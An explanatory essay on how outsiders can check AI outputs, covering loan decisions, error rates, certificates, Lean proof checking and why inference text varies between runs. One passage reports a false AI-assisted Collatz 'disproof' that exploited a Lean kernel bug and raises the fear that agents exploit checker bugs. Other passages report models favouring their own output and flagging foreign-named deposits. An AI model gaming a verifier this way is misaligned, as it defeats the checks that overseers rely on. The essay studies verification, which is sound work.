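# Can outsiders check what an AI system produces, and what does checking require?

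## What does it mean for an outsider to check an AI output?

Banks, insurers, employers and public offices use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs. The people affected do not build or run these systems, and neither do most of the journalists, courts and authorities who might examine a decision on their behalf. All of them are *outside observers*, who have to judge a system's output without having built or run the system, and who need not trust those who did.

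Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 15,000 euros and uploads her payslips and three months of bank statements. Under the bank's written policy, an applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of her income gets no loan. The bank's software combines the policy with her documents and sends them to a language model, which another company, the *provider*, runs on its own machines. The model returns a refusal with a one-sentence reason: debt payments take up 46 per cent of income. The applicant wants to know whether to contest it. A journalist has heard of similar refusals and suspects that people with foreign surnames get more of them. A regulator wants to know whether the bank follows its written policy when it lends.

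The case is invented, but it closely resembles current lending practice. Banks let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules (PYMNTS, *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*, 2026). Mortgage firms have begun to use language models in their workflows (Toles, Lu and colleagues, *MortarBench*, 2026). Kenya's central bank wants banks to seek approval before using AI to accept or reject loans (Ngugi, *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve*).

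The applicant, the journalist and the regulator might be asking any of five things:

- **Is the answer right?** Do her debt payments exceed 40 per cent of her income, so that the policy requires a refusal?
- **Did the named system produce it?** The bank told the regulator which model it uses. Did that model, in that version, write this refusal?
- **What happened, and in what order?** Which documents did the software load, and did an employee look at the file before the letter went out?
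- **Why did it decide so?** Did the debt ratio lead to the refusal, or did something else in the file, such as her surname?
- **Would another reasonable procedure have decided otherwise?** A different model of similar quality might have approved her. So might the same model on a second run.

### How a language model produces the refusal

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its *weights*, the numbers set during training, turn the text so far into a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Running a trained model this way is called *inference*.

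Suppose the text has reached the word "Decision" and the weights give "refuse" a probability of 55 per cent and "approve" 45. The same application will end in refusal in about 55 runs out of 100. If the reason comes after the decision, it also depends on which word was drawn. A setting called *temperature* sharpens or flattens the odds. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 would raise "refuse" from 55 to about 88 per cent, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. A random-number generator makes the draws, starting from a number called the *seed*. The same seed gives the same draws, and so the same text, if the probabilities are also the same.

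A model can reach different decisions on the same request. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a paraphrase of Airbnb's refund policy and a request from a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. At temperature 1.0 and with no seed set, the model approved the refund in three of six identical runs. The researchers had deliberately chosen a hard case. They wrote 310 candidate requests under nine policies and kept the 65 that the model approved in one, two or three of four trial runs. When they ran those 65 another 34 times each, the model approved only 24 of them between a quarter and three quarters of the time. So some decisions are close to coin tosses, though probably a minority. One remedy is to ask the model an odd number of times and take the majority answer, as *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*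 (2026) does when it uses a model to predict how voters would vote.

Asking again helps little when a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Toles and colleagues asked models each of their mortgage questions more than once, with a different set of documents each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on one set if it had got that question wrong, rather than right, on another.

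The bank in the example never handles the model's weights. It sends a request over a network and receives text, so the bank is itself something of an outsider to the model. The provider may replace the model without changing its name. Even the same input can produce different answers for reasons on the provider's side. Besides random sampling, *STALE* (2026) lists how requests are grouped into batches and differences between the endpoints that serve a model.

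### One yes does not bring the others

Even if the regulator establishes that the named model wrote the refusal, the refusal may rest on a miscounted debt. The best model that Toles and colleagues tested on questions about bank statements and loan files scored 80.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. A typical error was mistaking a personal loan for a "buy now, pay later" purchase.

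The sum may also be right even though nobody can tell which model did it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a smaller version of this problem. The researchers requested the model by a name that means "the latest version", and they did not log which version answered in their main runs. They did log it for a separate series of 2,250 requests on the same day, and the same version answered all of them. The main runs very likely used that version too, but this is an inference from other requests.

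A correct answer also does not show why the system gave it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history, so comparing their answers on those cases could not have told them apart. The journalist's suspicion about surnames is also plausible. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits that differed only in the sender's name into bank statements and asked seven models which ones could be of foreign origin. The models picked out 15.7 per cent of the deposits from senders with English names and 74.0 per cent of those from senders with non-English names.

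A full record of events would not show why the model decided as it did. In another part of their experiment, Yao and colleagues showed the model three past cases next to the hot-water request. When all three were labeled "deny", the model approved the refund in none of six runs; when the same cases were labeled "approve", it approved in all six. Yet the one reason they print from those approvals cites the policy's rule on amenities and does not mention the past cases. A log of that run would show that the past cases were in the input, but it took an experiment to find that their labels had changed the decision.

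A different procedure might still have approved the loan. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes whether a prediction matches the facts from whether an equally valid model would have given a different one. The two are related, since accurate models agree more often, but a correct refusal can still depend on which model the bank happened to pick. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that a loan applicant may fairly question the objectivity of a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

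Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, shows how much the choice of procedure can matter by comparing several models on 20,000 real applications to a lender in southern Europe. A simple statistical model gave a disadvantaged group a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, so its rate of favourable outcomes was about two thirds of the rate for other applicants. A neural network was more accurate but had a ratio of 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by about one point on a 100-point scale. A bank could defend any of these choices, but they would not all refuse the same people. However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that even where many equally good models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that disagreement stays far below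 the theoretical worst case. A refused applicant therefore cannot assume that another model would have accepted her, and someone would have to run one to find out.

### Checkability

It is tempting to ask whether the refusal is checkable, full stop. The question has no answer until someone adds which claim about it, who is checking, what they can get at and how much work they can put in. A claim is *checkable* for an observer, with a given access and effort, if the observer has a test of it with known rates of two errors:

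$$\alpha=\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{claim false}),\qquad \beta=\Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{claim true}).$$

The applicant has her payslips, her statements and the letter, so she can check the 46 per cent with a calculator in ten minutes, but she has no way to check whether her surname affected the decision. The journalist can send in pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name, which tests the system's general behaviour but gives little evidence about this one file. The journalist has *black-box access*, which means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. The regulator may be able to order the bank to hand over its records, but has enough staff to examine only a few files. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which also uses a loan-assessment system as its example, argues similarly that such a system is opaque in different ways to different people, because their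 roles require different knowledge.

The claim has to be definite. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "our lending is fair" is too vague to qualify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, is stricter and requires the policy, scope, records and decision rule to be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence. The check must also test that same claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim from the artefact that someone runs and from the resulting verdict. If the regulator's script applies last year's policy, with a limit of 50 per cent, its verdict on the applicant's file may be accurate but applies to a different claim.

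Effort feeds directly into the error rates. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written document with 40 claims, 2 of them false, of which a checker examines 5 at random. Even if the checker never misjudges a claim she looks at, the document passes whenever both false ones fall outside her sample:

$$\alpha=\frac{35\cdot 34}{40\cdot 39}\approx 0.76.$$

She would have to examine 31 of the 40 to bring this below 5 per cent. A pass after examining only 5 is very weak evidence that the document is clean. If one document in ten is bad in this way and the rest are clean, a document that passes still has a 7.8 per cent chance of being bad, compared with 10 per cent before the check.

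Both rates matter, because a test can get a perfect score on one while failing completely on the other. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) had two AI verifiers judge files of evidence about computer-network tasks. Both accepted all 6 sound files, so β was zero, but they also accepted all 24 files in which the researchers had planted a visible defect. A simple rule-based checker classified all 30 files correctly, but only because its rules covered exactly the four kinds of defect planted.

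An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of output. The automatic checker for scientific computations in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) wrongly accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.38 per cent) and wrongly rejected 6 of 400 valid ones (1.5 per cent). All six wrong rejections were among the 24 valid geometric outputs, so the wrong-rejection rate, β, was 25 per cent for geometric results.

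How low the error rates should be is partly a question of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* makes this point about statistical tests in general. In the loan case, if a check wrongly accepts the claim that the refusal followed the policy, the applicant goes without a loan she was due, whereas if it wrongly rejects the claim, the bank has to do a second review. The applicant and the bank will therefore want different tests.

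### Transparency, trust and correctness

Transparency means that information about a system's design, its data and how it reaches decisions is available. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats transparency as separate from independent assessment, though helpful to it. In the loan example, the applicant can check the debt ratio without seeing any code, and even if the bank published all its code, she would still not know that this code had handled her file. The talk *Accountable Algorithms* describes the same difficulty for authorities, who have little assurance that the rules they are shown match the decisions people get.

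Trust is an attitude, and people can have good grounds for it without checking the case at hand. A method can deserve trust even if no one understands how it works, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes in discussing simulations and machine learning. A bank with a long record of sound decisions may also deserve some trust. A check reduces how much trust the observer needs, but the observer usually has to place the remaining trust in someone or something else. For example, a regulator who reads the bank's log relies on whoever wrote it.

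An answer can be correct or incorrect even if nobody can establish which. Suppose the bank defends the refusal by saying that the applicant would have defaulted. That is either true or false, but she never got the loan, so nobody can observe whether she would have repaid it. At best, outsiders can check how often such predictions come true for people who did get loans.

### Testable by others

The demand that other people be able to test a finding before it counts is much older than AI, and philosophers call it *intersubjective verifiability*. In 1934, Karl Popper called a scientific statement objective if different people can test it, which is one of several senses of the word. The philosopher Helen Longino later asked what a community needs for such testing to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her conditions as avenues for criticism, shared standards, criticism that changes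 practice, and equal intellectual authority among qualified practitioners. Most of these conditions are poorly met in the applicant's case. She can write a letter of complaint, but the bank sets the standard and decides whether the complaint changes anything. Her file is also private, so few other people could test the refusal. The definition of checkability therefore has to specify who the observer is and what access they have.

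Early on, scientists also faced the problem of how to know a test's error rates. The sociologist Harry Collins called it the experimenter's regress. To trust a result, you must know that the apparatus is reliable, but to know that, you must already know that it gives correct results. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that researchers can escape this circle through reasoned judgment, using calibration among other checks. In the loan example, the regulator could test her script on fifty made-up files in which the refusal plainly breaks the policy. If it flags all fifty, that is good evidence that it catches such cases, but a script that misses 6 per cent of them would still flag all fifty about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to files that resemble the ones she wrote.

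## When can the answer be checked without knowing how it was produced?

The applicant can test the bank's figure of 46 per cent with a calculator, without knowing anything about the language model. Some answers, like this figure, take far less work to test than to find, and a wrong one fails the test no matter who or what proposed it.

Some answers come with a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes them easy to verify. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them to check the answer. Without them, someone dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes would not get a whole number until the twenty-third attempt, with 83.

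As numbers get longer, finding their factors gets harder much faster than checking them does, and RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, depends on this gap. Researchers gauge RSA's safety with public challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition used the company's AI coding agent to factor RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits, or 862 bits. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking an RSA key of that size is about as hard as breaking a 74-bit symmetric key, which has roughly 19 sextillion possible values. Sixteen days after Lu, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Anyone can check either result by multiplying the factors, without inspecting the agents' code. For RSA-260, this means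 multiplying two 130-digit numbers, which takes a laptop no noticeable time. PrimePages (2026) prints the larger factor in full in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

A mathematical counterexample can also be checked without knowing how it was found. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a list of numbers, say x, y and z, and compute a new list by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample found with the model Claude Fable. To check it, a reader computes nine derivatives, combines them into the determinant and confirms that x, y and z cancel out, leaving a non-zero number. The reader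 then checks that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no other map can undo it.

Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of code that verifies it. Alpöge had announced the result in a casual social media post, quoted in the Monash Lens headline *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, but the informality did not prevent others from checking it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with separate proof-checking software and noted that other verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

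Often only one of the two possible answers has a short certificate. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no list of well-behaved maps would have proved it. The loan decision has the same asymmetry. Suppose the applicant earns 2,500 euros a month and the bank's letter lists debt payments of 700, 300 and 150 euros, each matched to a line in her statements. Together, the payments are 46 per cent of her income. If all three are debts, the list is enough to justify the refusal, because any debt the model overlooked could only raise the ratio. If the 150 euros turn out to be a gym membership, the ratio drops to exactly 40 per cent and the policy no longer requires a refusal. But approval would depend on her having no other debts, which a list of the debts the model found cannot show.

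### How a computer checks a proof

Establishing a claim about infinitely many cases requires a proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

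The process starts with a *formal statement*, which expresses the claim in Lean's language. A *proof object* then records every inference as data. Suppose h is a proof of A, and f is a proof that A implies B. Lean treats f as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so "f applied to h" is a proof of B. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps nested inside one another. Finally, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every function receives the kind of input it requires and that the whole object proves the formal statement. The kernel rejects the object if any inference fails these checks, whether a mathematician, a language model or chance produced it.

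Until recently few proofs were formalized, because people had to write out every detail by hand. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 work-years and is 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

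The biggest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct on the basis of four checks.

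The first concerned the statement. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained one:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

Zeta is undefined at 1, but Lean's version of the function needs some value there, so the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this work more than a year earlier, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the proof. Secondly, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Thirdly, volunteers checked whether the code had redefined a term somewhere in its 17 million lines and so proved something easier under the same name. They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.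 Fourthly, Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other programmers checked the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the logs and instructions for repeating the checks. The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. A home computer couldn't manage this, but a university easily could. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a second set of checks, run on servers at the University of Waterloo, with the same outcome. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. The files and the checkers are public, so readers don't have to rely on the mathematicians' word, which would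 otherwise be a serious weakness.

The checkers also produced a few false alarms. One, lean4lean, hit its default step limit in 5 of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two others could not handle one construction in the proof and gave no verdict.

### Who checks the checker?

Wrong acceptances are the more serious danger, and one had happened four months earlier. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker written by different people, accepted it too. Three days later another researcher reduced the exploit to a small example and reported it, and Lean's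 developers pushed a fix within an hour.

AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people feared that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this unasked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Part of the response was to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36. Breitner contributed con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement. That proof must also be checked, and it assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The circle that Harry Collins described for laboratory instruments therefore remains, but it shrinks to assumptions that nearly all of mathematics shares. Nobody can put an exact number on α, the rate of wrong acceptances, for half a dozen checkers together, but for the Riemann proof it is surely tiny.

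### What the kernel leaves to people

A kernel establishes that a proof object proves a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the headline. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though it still compiles. A proof of it would fail, but an equally small mistake could make the formal version of a hard theorem trivially true, and then a proof would pass.

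An expert spots this kind of mistake quickly in two lines, but some statements are far longer. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-generated library that the company Axiom used for its formal proof. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. Sometimes the code that comes with a paper leaves out the main theorem. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code for their theorems. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of those does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code always does, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" might well assume so.

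The written argument may also differ from the formal one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested, because it allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but the check gives no assurance about the text that people read, and anyone who wants to reuse a step from that text has to verify it separately.

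The axioms also need checking, because Lean lets users assume statements without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland and Rubinstein both found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on.

The kernel that checks a proof does not check who deserves credit for it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts then examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted it but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human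 work the proof relies on. The Navier–Stokes announcement had led to a similar dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People can check a certificate without knowing how the proof was produced, but they need to know that to settle disputes over credit.

### Proofs that nobody can read

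Reading Alpöge's code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. In 1979, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether something that no person can take in can be a proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had by then proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to go through well over a thousand cases.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. No one could do that with the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Accepting the theorem meant trusting that a machine had run properly, and Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had accepted something like experimental evidence. In the same year, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked formal proofs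 that computer programs are correct, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it elsewhere and fail to refute it, and that nobody will do this for machine-made verifications because they are long and dull.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He argued that people needed to survey proofs only because they long had no other way to check them. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that long hand calculations already depend on the empirical belief that whoever did them made no mistakes.

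The events of 2026 favour these replies, at least on correctness. On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that, about eight hours later, several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. People could survey that proof, but there was still less reason to trust it than the 17 million lines. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also expected that almost no theorem would ever get a full formal derivation, which AI has made untrue. Lipton later took an interest in the new tools, and *The Future of Mathematics?* (2020), on Lipton's blog, discusses Lean's potential to change mathematics.

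But they were right that trust needs a social process. For the Riemann proof, that process applied to the one-line statement, the Mathlib definitions behind it and the checkers. People can read all of these and have used them many times. *Accepted proofs* (2023) warns of growing myths about the correctness of computer proofs. The Collatz episode shows why people need to scrutinize the checkers.

Checking a proof does not require understanding it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are and puts the Riemann proof last. Rubinstein's working guide to it has 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. Progress may be quick, though. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version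 of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage if done badly.

### Answers that come with an interactive proof

A verifier can sometimes learn more by asking questions than from a certificate, which is a single message. Suppose a wine merchant claims that two wines taste different, but a customer cannot tell them apart. The customer tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass out of the merchant's sight, and asks which wine it is. If the wines are identical, the merchant can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers would therefore convince the customer that the wines differ, without revealing how the merchant tells them apart.

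Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. A prover P tries to convince a verifier V, who has limited time and can toss coins. Two conditions define it:

$$\text{completeness: if the claim is true, } \Pr(V\text{ accepts }P)\ge 1-\beta,$$
$$\text{soundness: if the claim is false, } \Pr(V\text{ accepts }P^*)\le\alpha\ \text{ for every prover }P^*.$$

These are the two error rates from the definition of checkability, but the bound α must also hold against *every* prover, including one that knows the test and tries to cheat. A regulator can't establish such a bound by trying her script on fifty sample files, because a bank could design its files to pass.

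Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum apply this to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). On most inputs, their *self-proving model* gives a correct answer and convinces a fixed verifier that it is correct. The verifier is sound, so on any input, any model has only a small probability of getting it to accept a wrong answer. The user can therefore rely on each answer that passes, whereas a model's average accuracy doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right.

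Their test problem was the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 8,051 and 8,633 it is 97. The model has to add two multipliers, here −15 and 14, because

$$14\times 8633-15\times 8051=97 .$$

A model can prove that 97 is the greatest common divisor of 8,051 and 8,633 by supplying the equation 14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97. Any number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633 must also divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 97. Since 97 divides both, it is the greatest. The verifier needs only a few multiplications and divisions to check this. Researchers trained a small language model on examples of exchanges that the verifier had accepted, and the model then proved its answer about 60 per cent of the time. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted raised this to about 78 per cent. Training on examples that also spelled out the intermediate steps worked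 better still, at about 96 per cent. When the model gives no valid proof, the user should set the answer aside, even though it may be correct.

Outsiders can check an answer without knowing how it was produced only if someone can write a verifier for the problem. Interactive proofs can also show that a computation ran as specified, but a correctly run model can still give a wrong answer.

### Answers without a certificate

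No calculation can settle which of two research proposals is more promising, and carrying out the projects might take years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge such questions. The researchers collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, human judgment has to serve as the right answer, so they looked for pairs on which people agree. The best model matched the human preference in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for an experienced researcher.

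With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. The best model's score was at the edge of that range, and the best of several models is more likely to get there by luck than any one of them. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), and two scored near chance and one below it. So there is little evidence that models can do this task, although many of them are far better at mathematics than most of the people who wrote the labels. Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with researchers, who may all be wrong about which projects succeed.

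Experts can instead grade the work themselves. The research group Epoch AI did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), using tasks from its own work and the standard it expects of its employees. None of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions that a computer can mark, so a buyer who relied on them would have missed the difference. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings, faults that only a reader who knows the subject would notice.

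Using another model to grade answers can save time over grading by hand, but in Epoch's results the models rated their own output above better work by people. An outsider can at least measure this bias before relying on an AI judge, by having experts grade a sample and comparing their grades with the judge's. The sample has to include human work that is better than the model's, because a judge biased towards AI output may look reliable when it grades only AI answers.

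## Can an outsider run the system again and get the same output?

An outsider may be able to run the system again and compare the outputs, even if nobody can write a verifier for the answer. What counts as a match depends on the claim being checked.

If the bank states that the named model wrote the refusal exactly as it stands, a rerun confirms this only if it produces *identical text*. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) counts evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests (which check that an update has not broken anything) among the tasks that need reruns to match bit for bit. The journalist's suspicion is about how often the system refuses people with foreign surnames, so a second round of made-up applications only has to show *the same distribution of outputs*, here meaning similar refusal rates, whatever the wording of the letters. The applicant wants to know whether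 the policy requires a refusal, so for her, two runs agree if they reach *the same conclusion*.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a model rejects an application in 55 per cent of runs, its distribution of decisions may stay the same from day to day, yet two runs will agree only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.505). Comparing distributions also takes many runs. After 100 reruns, an estimate of that 55 per cent could still be off by ten points.

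### Why the text can change when random sampling is off

The same request often produces different text, even at temperature zero, when the software makes no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

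$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1 .$$

Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because writing 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits and the usual format keeps about 16. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences are common but usually much smaller. Horace He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

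To compute its token probabilities, a language model adds up long lists of numbers on GPUs, chips that spread the work over many cores. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation that outputs vary between runs mainly because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. Some GPU programs do add results in order of arrival, but a language model generating text usually runs none of them. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes such additions as uncommon in this setting.

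The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a *batch*, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two cores. If the request is alone in the batch, each core adds two of the numbers, and the chip then adds the two partial sums. With four requests in the batch, both cores have enough to do, so one core adds all four numbers of a request from left to right. Take the numbers 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and suppose the chip keeps three digits:

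$$(100+0.4)+(0.4+0.4)\;\to\;100+0.8\;\to\;101,$$
$$((100+0.4)+0.4)+0.4\;\to\;100 .$$

The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. If exactly the same requests arrived together again, the server would give the same answers, but no single user can arrange that. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that in those models, other people's requests can affect which experts process a token.

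These differences rarely change which token is most probable. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can swap them, and the model then continues from a different token. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to the model Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent them again while the server was handling several requests at once. The first few hundred tokens of an answer typically matched. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

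Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the answers differed there only in wording.

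This makes identical text a poor test of which model wrote a long answer. If a regulator accepted only an exact match, an honest provider would fail at least 92 per cent of the time (β ≥ 0.92, as defined earlier), because even the most common Feynman answer appeared in only 7.8 per cent of runs. A one-sentence refusal would probably match much more often, since the Feynman answers were identical for their first hundred tokens. But many other models could write the same short sentence, so a match would be weak evidence that the named model wrote it.

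### What identical text costs

The remedy is *batch-invariant computation*, in which the software adds up the numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size. This is hardest to do for attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. The software normally splits a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into a convenient number of equal parts, such as four parts of 250, to spread the work across several cores. The batch-invariant version cuts after every 256 tokens, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

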